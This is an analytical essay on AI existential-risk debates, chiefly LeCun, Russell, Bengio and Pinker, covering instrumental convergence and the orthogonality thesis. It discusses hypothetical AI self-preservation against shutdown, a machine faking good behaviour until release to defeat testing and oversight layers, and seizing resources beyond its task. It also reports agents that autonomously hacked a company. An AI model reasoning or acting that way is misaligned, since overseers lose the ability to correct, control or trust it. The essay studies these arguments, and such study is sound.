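Intelligence does not make anything invulnerable. But LeCun's virus kills people who failed to avoid it, and a machine that understood its own weaknesses would have reason to guard against them. It might run in several places at once, or give people no cause for alarm until it was too late to attack it. How well this reply works depends on how capable the machine is and how early people notice that something is wrong. Bengio made the point about timing in the last comment of the thread, arguing that misalignment used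 to do limited and local damage because the agents were only "weak humans", but that more powerful agents would leave less warning and less time to react.

LeCun's fifth reply was that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This reply relies on a safeguard outside the machine, so it denies premise 4. If the defender always won, the reply would also deny premise 5. Bengio had read Russell's remark about the NRA as a worry that the defenders would be armed and could themselves be misaligned. LeCun said the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people.

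The word "jurisdiction" hides the difficulty of specifying the defender's objective. Somebody would have to define which machines count as having gone wrong and what the defender may damage in stopping them, which is the value-alignment problem again. This problem would be narrower than aligning a general-purpose machine, and might well be easier. LeCun's "every time" is much harder to believe. He gave no evidence for it, and a defender may have to guard many routes when its opponent needs only one.

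LeCun called his list "escalating solutions", and several layers of protection are better than one. Suppose there are four layers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But a machine that concealed its bad behaviour could defeat several layers at once, because people don't amend an objective, cut off the power or send in the police when they think everything is fine. In the worst case, one successful deception gets past all four, and the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent. Neither LeCun nor Russell discussed how independent the layers would be, although much of their disagreement depends on it.

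### "Emotions of survival"

It is less clear from LeCun's next comment that he understood the argument. Russell had just written that the behaviour he worried about had nothing to do with building emotions of survival, power or domination into machines, so anyone who argued against building them in was "completely missing the point". LeCun replied that it was completely missing the point to argue that "emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior".

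This sentence misstates Russell's position by attributing to him the view he had just denied, and LeCun had the correct version in front of him. LeCun was probably more interested in turning Russell's phrase back on him than in describing his position. Earlier in the same comment, LeCun said that "simple terms in the objective" could prevent the behaviour, which is a relevant reply whether the behaviour comes from emotions or from planning.

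LeCun also uses the word "emotion" in an unusual way. The Decoder reports that in a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, he defined emotions as the anticipation of outcomes, so a machine that could predict whether an action would help or hinder its goal would have something equivalent to emotions. By this definition, a coffee robot that foresaw its own shutdown would have an emotion of survival, and LeCun's sentence would be a fairly accurate report of premise 3. But he didn't explain this usage in 2019, and Russell had clearly been talking about emotions that someone builds into a machine.

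### Are instrumental goals weaker than built-in ones?

In the same comment, LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". As evidence, he cited the lack of domination behaviour in non-social animals such as orangutans.

LeCun had already used orangutans as an example at the World Science Festival in New York. According to AiPT!'s *[WSF18] ‘Teach Your Robots Well’* (2018), he said that they are almost as smart as we are but have no drive to conquer because they are not social animals. He was arguing only that intelligence does not bring a desire to conquer, as he later did in the article with Zador. In the thread, he needed orangutans to show that a reason to dominate has little force without an instinct behind it, which is much harder to show.

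Primatologists would also qualify the description, because male orangutans do compete for dominance. Adult orangutans spend much of their time alone and don't live in troops with a ruler, but fully grown males, which have large cheek pads, generally don't tolerate one another. They make long calls that other males often avoid, and they sometimes fight and injure each other, especially over females.

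Even if orangutans never sought dominance, that would not show that instrumental goals are weak. An animal that forages alone for scattered fruit gains little from ruling others of its species, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict that it would try. It also may not plan far enough ahead to see any advantage. To test LeCun's claim, we would need an animal that could see that dominance would get it something it badly wanted, was able to achieve dominance, and still didn't try.

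People pursue instrumental goals with determination. Hardly anyone has an instinct to sit accountancy exams, but some people give up years of evenings to pass them. LeCun's own account of social control relies on this determination. In the thread he described "don't steal" as an instrumental subgoal that laws create by threatening punishment. If such goals were always weak, laws would have little effect, and he could not cite them as proof that we know how to correct bad objectives.

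For a machine like the coffee robot, the strength of an instrumental goal is how much achieving it raises the expected reward. Designers can outweigh that goal by building another term into the reward, as they did with the penalty for harming the person, but a term is not stronger just because it is built in.

### Bengio's summary and LeCun's list

Bengio summarised the argument partway through. By his account, LeCun and Zador said it would be stupid to give machines dominance instincts, and Russell said that dangerous behaviour could arise without them, through imperfect value alignment and instrumental subgoals. LeCun and Zador then said it would be stupid not to program in proper "laws of robotics". Russell feared that some gap would always remain, and that a powerful enough AI could exploit it, as powerful corporations do when they act legally but immorally.

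He concluded that the dispute came down to whether we can handle value misalignment. He wasn't sure we can, but it seemed reasonable to him to think that we will. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining existential risk.

No one else had mentioned 99.9 per cent, so it is not a report of anybody's estimate. But it explains how people could agree about the odds and still disagree about the danger. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths. One person may want to stop at odds that another takes to mean the problem is nearly solved.

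Zador agreed with "much of" the summary, and said that value alignment was important and not yet solved. He still thought killer robots distracted people from more serious problems, though he allowed that they could be a metaphor for all the frightening results of a powerful technology. LeCun didn't say whether he accepted the summary as a whole. He offered two corrections, saying that designing objectives for superhuman entities is not a new problem and that the defensive machines would be police. Neither correction contradicts Bengio's account of what Russell believed.

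LeCun then said that until there was some visible path towards autonomous machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), published on 10 October, opened with this remark. It also printed Russell's example and all five of LeCun's replies, so within two weeks of the Scientific American article, the public could read the argument it had left out.

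Russell's answer was that nobody needs to know how a future system will achieve its objective in order to see that achieving the wrong one would be a problem. LeCun said that no good design existed for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, although there were plenty for games and simple simulations. Then he tried to list what he and Russell agreed on:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
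- People must therefore be able to update objective functions.
- They must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as we educate children.

He wrote that perhaps they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that had a badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective and was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

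With this list, LeCun moves well away from "moronic objectives" and accepts that competent people will set objectives with bad effects they did not foresee, which is most of what Russell wanted him to concede about premise 4. He and Russell still disagree about whether people can correct the objective in time. The word "somehow" suggests that LeCun could not see how an objective might become impossible to modify, except through some strange design error. Bostrom and Omohundro's explanation was that the machine itself has reason to prevent the modification. LeCun never described this part of their argument, so it is hard to know whether he had rejected it or overlooked it. Russell didn't spell it out in the thread either.

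### LeCun's position since 2019

LeCun later turned his safeguard terms into a general design. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called for machines that learn how the world works, plan actions to fulfil an objective, and are safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning. In the debate with Brown, he said these "objective-driven" systems would have hard-coded goals and guardrails against specific actions. He compared the guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans.

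A machine like this plans towards a goal, so it satisfies premise 2 more clearly than most systems of 2019 did. LeCun's answer to the original argument therefore depends even more on denying premise 4. His guardrails might be better than a penalty, since a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a strict prohibition. But people still have to decide which actions to prohibit, and the machine has to recognise them.

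Bengio now wants to avoid premise 2 altogether. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) presents his "Scientist AI" programme, which aims to separate understanding the world from having goals in it. We can use the laws of physics to calculate where a cannonball will land, though the laws contain no preference about where it lands. He thinks we can train an AI to make predictions without preferences too.

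LeCun and Bengio disagreed over this in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a statement that it attributes to LeCun. In the statement, LeCun reports Bengio's view that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. LeCun says he completely disagrees, since no system can do anything useful without an objective. In his view, large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants machines that can do nothing except fulfil the goals we give them, within guardrails.

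This fairly describes what Bengio proposes to build, but it leaves out what he wants to use it for. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a predictor without goals could estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and so act as a guardrail around AI agents that do have goals. That would be useful, and it might supply part of what LeCun's design needs. The omission is partly Bengio's fault, since he admitted that he could have explained this use better and that his presentations had concentrated on the predictors.

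LeCun's objection is also hard to reconcile with his other views. If LLMs have no objectives, and nothing without an objective can be useful, then LLMs are useless. But in the debate with Brown he acknowledged that they are useful tools. He may mean that a system without objectives cannot act usefully on its own, which is more plausible but does not count against Bengio's predictor.

Bengio's views have changed more than LeCun's since 2019. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his warning that companies racing for dominance in AI could bring humanity closer to extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In the 2019 thread, he had called such worries a reason for more research and did not expect such machines soon.

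LeCun now emphasizes the limits of current systems more, and so denies premise 5. He told his audience at Sciences Po that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. As Alliancy observes, he therefore disagrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the technology as well as the risk. However, in a conversation with Manyika, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that "we will still be their boss".

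In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule us. If he is right, people will have time to correct their mistakes, which makes his third reply much stronger.

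One of LeCun's premises in 2019 was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was a reasonable description of the systems that existed then, but according to Forlini, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The hack counts against LeCun's forecast that such machines were too remote to be worth discussing. It does not show whether he summarised Russell fairly in 2019.

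LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and design. But this explanation is close to Russell's account of the coffee robot, which does what its makers asked and harms someone because they forgot to rule out that harm. In 2019 LeCun thought that only incompetent engineers would leave out the safeguards. By his own account, some engineers at a leading AI company were incompetent in this way. He can still maintain that premise 4 is avoidable, but he has less reason to assume that people will avoid it.

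## Pinker's claim that AI fears project human dominance drives

LeCun and Zador argued that people fear intelligent machines because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Pinker had been making much the same argument since 2014, and he added that these people imagine machines behaving like ambitious men because they project a male human psychology onto intelligence in general.

Pinker is therefore claiming both that intelligence doesn't give machines a wish to rule and that people who worry about AI are projecting human motives onto it. The first claim could be true even if the second is unfair.

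### What Pinker wrote from 2014 to 2019

The argument first appeared in Pinker's comment on Lanier's Edge talk. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an excerpt from a later article, quotes the central passage, in which Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to "depose their masters, massacre bystanders, or take over the world", and added that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

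In his essay for Edge's 2015 question, Pinker turned the rhetorical question into a claim about what other people believe. He wrote that AI dystopias "assume that superhumanly intelligent robots would develop goals" such as deposing their masters. He granted that there have been occasional megalomaniacal despots, but attributed them to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He also found it revealing that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

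*Enlightenment Now* followed in early 2018. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract adapted from the book, Pinker attributes the fear to a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes something to Nietzsche's will to power and to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of everything that exists from lowest to highest. The extract does not contain the phrase "alpha-male". Pinker thinks the worriers reason that because humans have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a machine more intelligent than us would do the same to us. He says this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

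Pinker reused most of this in his 2019 essay on Wiener, but was clearer about where he thought the fear came from. He called the story of computers enslaving us in an "unstoppable quest for domination" the "original sci-fi dystopia", and distinguished it from a newer version in which machines subjugate us by accident while pursuing a goal we gave them. The term "alpha-male" appears only in the introduction printed above the essay, which quotes his earlier words, but he returned to the idea in his 2022 debate with Aaronson.

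Between 2014 and 2019, Pinker's emphasis shifted from the psychology of people who worry about AI to a mistake about intelligence, and then to a kind of fiction. But all four texts contain the sentence about being smart and wanting something, almost word for word.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to rule?

Pinker is right that a wish to rule is not part of intelligence, for the same reasons that LeCun and Zador were. His best example is the shmoo, a creature in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for hungry humans. An ingenious shmoo is not a contradiction, so intelligence doesn't have to come with ruthlessness.

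Pinker goes further when he writes that an AI designed by people "could just as easily" think like a shmoo. The orthogonality thesis implies only that such a mind is possible. He gives no argument about which minds would be easy for engineers to build.

The shmoo also illustrates what Pinker's argument leaves out. Suppose a highly capable shmoo's only goal is to be eaten by people. It has reason to avoid wolves, and to break out if somebody locks it in a cupboard, because either would stop people from eating it. It would protect itself until people could eat it, even though it has no drive to dominate. Whether it is safe to have around depends on what else it cares about, such as whether people are still hungry.

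Pinker misses this because he treats the pursuit of resources as something that evolution or a programmer has to build in. In the 2018 extract, he lists "amassing resources" and dominating rivals among the goals that come bundled with reasoning in human brains. In the 2015 essay, his example of a goal programmed into an AI is "commandeering energy". He doesn't consider in either passage a machine that seeks energy because its task requires it, which is Omohundro and Bostrom's explanation and premise 3 of the original argument. His comparison with jet planes also leaves out this possibility, since a plane can't work out that cattle would be useful to it.

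Pinker has another reply that doesn't depend on an AI's goals. He writes that even an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster microprocessor to run on but still needs somebody to manufacture it, in a plant that uses enormous amounts of energy and imports its materials from all over the world. Pinker also regards intelligence as a collection of separate skills, not a single power to solve any problem, and describes the AI systems of the time as idiot savants. With these arguments he denies premise 5, that the machine is capable enough to succeed, and he could be right about that even if everything he wrote about alpha males was wrong.

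In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden who writes about the risks of AI, finds these gaps in ability less reassuring. He gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. Researchers built a program that solves these puzzles better than people do, apparently without grasping that a box pushed into a corner stays there forever, which every human player soon notices. He sees no clear reason why a machine couldn't be equally good at a bigger task, such as taking over the world, while lacking common sense. But Sokoban is a tiny and perfectly predictable world, so the example is only weak evidence that a machine could do this.

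### Is Pinker misstating the orthogonality thesis?

Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is so close to the orthogonality thesis that it would be hard to accept one and reject the other. He presents the remark as his own view rather than as an account of Bostrom's, so he doesn't misstate the thesis.

However, Pinker presents the claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals as a correction to people who fear AI, when Bostrom had published it in 2012 as one of the reasons for concern. A reader of *Enlightenment Now* could easily conclude that people worried about AI believe intelligence does determine a machine's goals. But if it did, we could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be kind.

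Pinker isn't entirely consistent in treating goals as extraneous to intelligence. In a January 2019 letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he wrote that a machine pursuing only one goal would be artificial but "not in the least bit" intelligent. He makes a similar claim in the 2018 extract, that the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an optional addition to it. If a machine that pursues only one goal can't be intelligent, then intelligence rules out some goals, so goals aren't extraneous to it.

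Pinker may mean only that weighing goals against each other is a skill, like planning, that any intelligent system would have. That would be consistent, but a machine with only one goal has nothing to weigh it against, and on his own account its intelligence can't supply other goals. He would then need a different reason to think that nobody will build such a machine.

### "Why would it want to?"

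Pinker comes closest to the original argument in the 2015 essay. He says that roboticists will build in safeguards, using the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors. He then asks whether an AI would deliberately disable the safeguards, and adds, "Why would it want to?"

Omohundro had explained in 2008 why a machine might disable its safeguards. His chess robot has a reason to get around anything that stops it from playing chess. Pinker doesn't mention this argument, and his next sentence is the one about alpha-male psychology. The only explanation he gives readers for why anyone expects a machine to disable its safeguards is that they imagine it as a domineering man.

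Pinker misstates the case for AI risk in this passage. He is right that Omohundro and Bostrom expect some machines to seek power over people, but he gives the wrong reason for their prediction and then refutes that reason. The "dystopias" he mentions might be films, but the "techno-prophets" a few lines later are people, and Edge's prompt had mentioned Bostrom.

The later texts are fairer because Pinker no longer implies that a lust for power is the only fear about AI. He separately discusses machines that do harm by accident. But the passages about domination are still incomplete, because he never mentions in them that a machine might seek power as a means to some ordinary goal.

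Pinker also gets the history of the two fears wrong. In 2018 he wrote that the "existential guardians" noticed the danger of badly chosen goals only when evil robots had begun to seem "too kitschy to take seriously", which makes the better argument look like a replacement for a failed one. But a year later he credited Wiener with anticipating the danger of badly chosen goals in a book from the early 1950s, well before HAL appeared on screen. He also compares the fear of evil robots to Frankenstein and the fear of badly chosen goals to King Midas, a much older story.

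### Whom does he accuse of projecting?

A charge of projection is a claim about particular people's minds, so it needs evidence about those people. The 2015 essay names nobody. The 2018 extract names Elon Musk, who called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that it could "spell the end of the human race". Both quotations describe how bad the danger is but don't explain why a machine would harm anyone, so they can't show that either man was projecting. In 2019 Pinker wrote that several contributors to the same book had amplified Wiener's "dire worries", but he didn't name them.

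Pinker's only other evidence is his remark, perhaps meant partly as a tease, that the prophets never imagine an AI developing along female lines. This is wrong about Bostrom, because the orthogonality thesis allows for minds with no desire to dominate, and his own pi machine is one of them. Expecting an AI to have women's motives would also be projection, since evolution shaped those motives too. And a woman with no wish to dominate her neighbours usually has other motives that protect them, such as affection or respect for the law, which a machine with no such wish could lack.

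Russell, who contributed to the 2014 Edge discussion alongside Pinker, was worried about AI without projecting human drives onto it. He wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He explicitly ruled out a dominance drive, writing that a sufficiently capable system would prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed, reproduced much of Russell's comment on its website.

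The institute introduced the extract by saying that Russell was describing the institute's own position. In 2018, Pinker named the institute as one of several that wealthy technologists had funded to discover new existential threats. By then its explanation had been public for more than three years, and nothing in it depended on projecting human motives onto machines.

Pinker may not have seen Russell's comment when he wrote his own. His name comes eight places before Russell's in the list of commenters on Lanier's Edge page, so Pinker wrote first if the list follows the order of replies. The contributors to the 2015 question also had not seen one another's answers. These are reasonable excuses for the two early texts but not for the two later ones.

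Even if Pinker had shown that some people were projecting, he would only have explained their fear. A domineering executive might fear AI because he expects every clever being to behave as he does. That is a bad reason, but Omohundro's chess robot would still have a reason to stay switched on.

### Häggström's account of a meeting in Brussels

Pinker may have heard the missing part of the argument in person before his book came out. On 19 October 2017, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology held a workshop in Brussels about whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. According to the panel's own account (STOA, 2018), Pinker gave the opening lecture. Häggström was one of four speakers who followed.

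Häggström (2019) writes in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* that Pinker repeated his 2014 mistakes in the discussion and added new ones. Häggström says he had pre-empted one of these "just minutes earlier" by explaining Omohundro and Bostrom's distinction between instrumental and final goals. In another post, he identified the mistake as one that the Swedish writer Johan Norberg had also made in a video. Norberg, citing Pinker, argued that natural selection made humans competitive and that a designed system "wouldn't have any kind of motivation like that". Häggström wrote that Pinker had said the same in Brussels.

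This is one participant's account, and he is a severe critic of Pinker. Boucher and Lawrie (2017), who reported on the workshop for the Parliament in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, confirm that both men took part. They summarise Häggström as arguing that the chances of serious harm may be small and little understood, but that the harm would be grave enough to take seriously. They don't mention instrumental goals or any exchange with Pinker, but they gave Häggström only one sentence and could easily have left these out. The Parliament also streamed the workshop, so other people could check Häggström's account.

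If this account is right, Pinker heard an explanation of premise 3 about four months before *Enlightenment Now* appeared. Publishers usually have a book's text mostly settled by then, so it would be unfair to say he wrote the book in defiance of that explanation. The account counts more against his 2019 essay, in which he again asked why robots would want to take over the world and again did not consider instrumental goals.

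It also makes it less likely that Pinker simply didn't know about instrumental convergence, which would be a kinder explanation. In comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum post about the 2022 debate, admirers of Pinker's books were dismayed that he still seemed not to know about the idea, and one suggested that he might never have read about it. He may not have, but if Häggström's memory is accurate, he had at least heard about it. He may not have taken it in, as can happen on a panel.

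Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London who also spoke in Brussels, later made a charge much like Pinker's. The four panellists' papers appeared in March 2018 in a collection whose Spanish edition is *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). In his paper, Bentley wrote that it is deeply mistaken to believe a superintelligent AI would want to harm us, and that this belief perhaps comes from observing how violent humans are. He compared future AIs to cats and dogs, which people have shaped to suit their needs and which are not planning to kill us all.

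On Twitter, Pinker recommended Bentley's chapter and said he had made similar arguments in *Enlightenment Now*. Häggström reported this and complained that Bentley gave no reason for rejecting the instrumental argument, even though he had cited Häggström's book and heard him explain the argument in Brussels. Bentley at least wrote "perhaps", which is more cautious than anything Pinker wrote about projection.

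### Did Pinker misreport Russell?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also lists AI experts who he says are "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe, and he includes Russell. Émile Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, objected to this and much else in a January 2019 Salon article, and told readers, "Don't assume that Pinker's scholarship is reliable."

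Pinker answered in his letter to Why Evolution Is True. He acknowledged that Russell worries about "poorly designed" AI systems, but pointed out that in the same article Russell had written "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five. Pinker took these as reasons the fears were ill-conceived in the first place. He accused Russell of a "two-step", in which people who spread fear about AI imagine outlandish machines without obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards.

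The article was Russell's answer to Edge's 2015 question. He wrote that increasingly capable machines whose values don't match ours could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems", and cited Omohundro and Bostrom. He gave the example of a machine that turns the reachable universe into paper clips. He then called for research on aligning machines with human values and said he didn't think this would be easy in practice.

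The reasons for optimism come after all that, and they are reasons to expect the research to succeed:

- People have left a vast record of what they do and of how they judge what others do.
- Machines can share what they learn about human values with one another.
- Companies have solid economic incentives to solve the problem.
- Learning what people value doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
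- A cautious machine that starts out very unsure of our values could consult us before it does anything serious.

The item about economic incentives is close to Pinker's own view, since he also expects manufacturers to want safe products. But the last item describes a kind of machine that researchers would still have to invent, and Russell concluded that the field would have to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. Two days after his first post, Häggström objected that proposing ways to avert a risk "is not the same thing as denying the risk".

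Pinker misstated Russell's position by listing him as "skeptical". The word could fit Russell only in a weak sense, since he wrote "perhaps" and never claimed that a catastrophe was likely. In that sense nearly everyone who works on the problem would count as a sceptic, including Häggström, and the list would be uninformative. The error is fairly serious because Russell had co-written the standard textbook, so his name gave the list unusual authority.

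The "two-step" accusation is better than the listing because it describes how Russell argues. But safety engineers argue the same way. They work out how a boiler would burst without a valve, and then they fit one. This reasoning would be a trick only if the valve were certain to be there anyway. Pinker and Russell disagree about whether AI is certain to have comparable safeguards, so Pinker can't assume that it is in order to show that Russell agrees with him.

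The 2018 extract has a similar problem with another of Russell's remarks, that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker quotes this to show that AI is like any other technology, developed gradually and constantly tested for safety. But in his 2014 Edge comment Russell had said there was cause for optimism "if we understand that this issue is an intrinsic part of AI". Pinker makes it sound as though AI researchers already thought as bridge builders do, when Russell wanted them to start.

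Torres had also complained that Pinker borrowed phrases from people who disagreed with him. Pinker replied that those quotations were "apt sayings" and that he had never attributed his own position to the writers. In one case he had quoted Eric Zencey's line about the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey told him that being seductive doesn't make such thinking wrong, and Pinker agreed. His reply is a fair defence of the Zencey quotation, but it doesn't excuse his list of sceptics, where he does attribute a position to Russell. The only correction Pinker mentioned making was to the name of a research centre.

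Russell answered Pinker later that year in his book *Human Compatible*. He quoted the lines from the 2015 essay about alpha males and female lines, and replied that a machine will pursue self-preservation and resources whether or not anybody builds in a desire for them, as subgoals of whatever objective it does have and regardless of its gender. This directly answers "Why would it want to?" and gives the explanation that Pinker had left out. Russell overstates the point, since some objectives give a machine no reason to gather resources, as Gallow's errand for a quart of milk shows. He was also answering a nearly five-year-old text, even though Pinker had since written at more length about goals that go wrong by accident.

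## Pinker's account of accidental harm and his 2020 conversation with Russell

In his 2019 essay on Wiener, Pinker gave several examples of machines doing accidental harm. An AI assigned to keep the water behind a dam at a set level floods a town. An AI assigned to maximise happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip. If it learned what happiness is from photographs of smiling faces, it instead fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

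None of these machines has power as a goal, and Pinker took the examples from people who worry about AI. But he calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because he thinks they depend on two absurd premises. One is that people could be gifted enough to design an omniscient and omnipotent AI, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that the AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

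### Brilliant designers who skip the tests

Omohundro and Bostrom did not assume that designers would be this reckless. Their argument requires a machine capable enough to achieve its goals even if people oppose it, which is much less than omniscience. No one has to hand over control, either. Omohundro's chess robot gets more computing power by breaking into other people's machines.

Bostrom also expected developers to run tests. In *Superintelligence*, he discussed keeping an AI in an enclosed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. He objected that a machine with a bad goal, if it were clever enough, would behave well until its release because good behaviour would get it out. He called this a treacherous turn. A critic could doubt that a machine would manage this, or think that careful testers would catch it.

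Pinker's contrast between gifted and idiotic designers also assumes that people who can build something understand how it will behave. This holds for bridges, but brewers made good beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it until it performs well, and they often can't explain why it does what it does. Competent engineers could therefore produce a very capable machine with a bad goal.

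### A machine that understands but doesn't care

Pinker's other premise confuses understanding what people want with having the same goal. Bostrom wrote that an AI built to make us happy may well understand that its programmers did not mean for it to implant electrodes in our brains. But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. It might, for example, act as they intended until they could no longer switch it off.

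In a 2013 forum post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, answered critics who said, much as Pinker did later, that a machine too stupid to understand our wishes would be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent machine would probably understand human values very well. But he worried that engineers have to give the machine its goals while it is still too simple to grasp what they want, and that by the time it could explain their mistake, it might have no reason to let them correct it.

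Pinker himself shows that understanding where your motives came from need not change them. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he explained how natural selection shaped human desires because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. He also wrote that he was childless by choice, and "if my genes don't like it, they can go jump in the lake". The comparison with AI has limits, since natural selection has no intentions and can't retrain people who choose not to reproduce, whereas engineers have intentions and can retrain a system that doesn't meet them.

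The smiley-face machine learned the wrong goal from its training photographs, so its failure isn't a misunderstood instruction either. It might correctly predict that people would hate the result.

Pinker's better argument is that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. If engineers could give a machine the goal of doing what its users mean, every improvement in its understanding would make it safer. Bensinger thought that giving it this goal was the hard part. Large language models make Bensinger's account of the order of events less convincing, because they learn a great deal about what people mean before their developers train them to be helpful. This supports Pinker, though a model can still be trained badly even if it understands a request perfectly.

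### Survival "at all costs"

Pinker made the same division between two kinds of threat in his conversation with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute released in June 2020. He began with the will to power, repeating that the ability to achieve a goal is distinct from the goal. He said that people who discuss existential risk call this the orthogonality thesis, which he considered just a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction. So he knew his opponents had a name for this idea, but still offered it as an objection to them.

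Pinker then stated the argument missing from his earlier texts about domination. Some people say, he explained, that a system can't achieve X if it doesn't exist, so it has to maximise its own survival "at all costs" as a subgoal of achieving X. This correctly explains the machine's behaviour without assuming a drive to dominate. It also shows that Pinker had already come across instrumental convergence when forum commenters wondered in 2022 whether he ever had.

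"At all costs" exaggerates Bostrom's view. He said that agents would often have an instrumental reason to survive, and he gave exceptions. But Pinker had some basis for the exaggeration, because Omohundro had written that systems were likely to do just about anything to avoid being destroyed, and Russell had told Vanity Fair that any risk to the coffee has to be countered.

Pinker called the argument fallacious and gave two counterexamples. One was his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. He added that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused to do as it was told when its power ran low. An iPhone does warn its owner about a low battery, but only because Apple built in the warning. The phone doesn't plan towards a goal, so premise 2 of the original argument is false in its case and nobody should expect it to defend itself.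 Pinker's remark about customers is more relevant. If customers won't buy machines that resist their owners, manufacturers have a reason to avoid making them, but this helps only if customers can spot the resistance before they buy.

His other counterexample was a bee that dies when it stings. Pinker said the bee is programmed to maximise the survival of the colony, not its own. But this is what we should expect if survival is only a means to some other goal. A living worker can keep feeding the colony, but stinging a bear may save it. Honeybee workers also tend not to start foraging, which is dangerous, until the last weeks of their lives, after they have done plenty of safer work. The bee doesn't calculate any of this, but it behaves like an agent that values its life for what it can do for the colony.

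The example of the bee isn't very reassuring either, because threats work badly against an agent that will die for its goal. If a machine predicted that destroying itself would get more paper clips made, no survival instinct would stop it, and the people in its way would be no safer.

Pinker concluded that it is not true "by definition" that an intelligent system has to maximise its own power or survival. Bostrom could agree, since he never claimed it was. Pinker reported the reasoning correctly but overstated Bostrom's conclusion, and Pinker's counterexamples refute only the overstated version.

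### Who was attacking a straw man?

Pinker said he had at first taken some of the famous examples of accidental harm for spoofs. He repeated that they were self-refuting and compared AI to a car. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he argued, because it also needs brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought that giving an AI one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first was "so self-evidently moronic" that engineers did not need a warning. LeCun had said much the same nine months earlier.

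Russell accused Pinker of using one straw man after another. He said Bostrom had never thought paper clips were one of the more likely ways for humanity to end, and that they were a thought experiment about how badly we judge the consequences of goals that seem innocuous. Pinker answered that he had been careful to avoid straw men, and that the example of an AI that gives people tumours to cure cancer came from Russell's own book.

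Pinker didn't invent the example, and he described it accurately. He and Russell disagree about its purpose. Pinker judged it as a forecast, and it is a ridiculous one. Russell used it as philosophers use counterexamples, to show that a plausible-sounding goal has a consequence nobody wants. He compared it to G. E. Moore's objections to defining goodness as pleasure, for which nobody calls Moore a naive idiot. Pinker leaves this purpose out of his summary, but Russell could have prevented some of the confusion by choosing duller examples.

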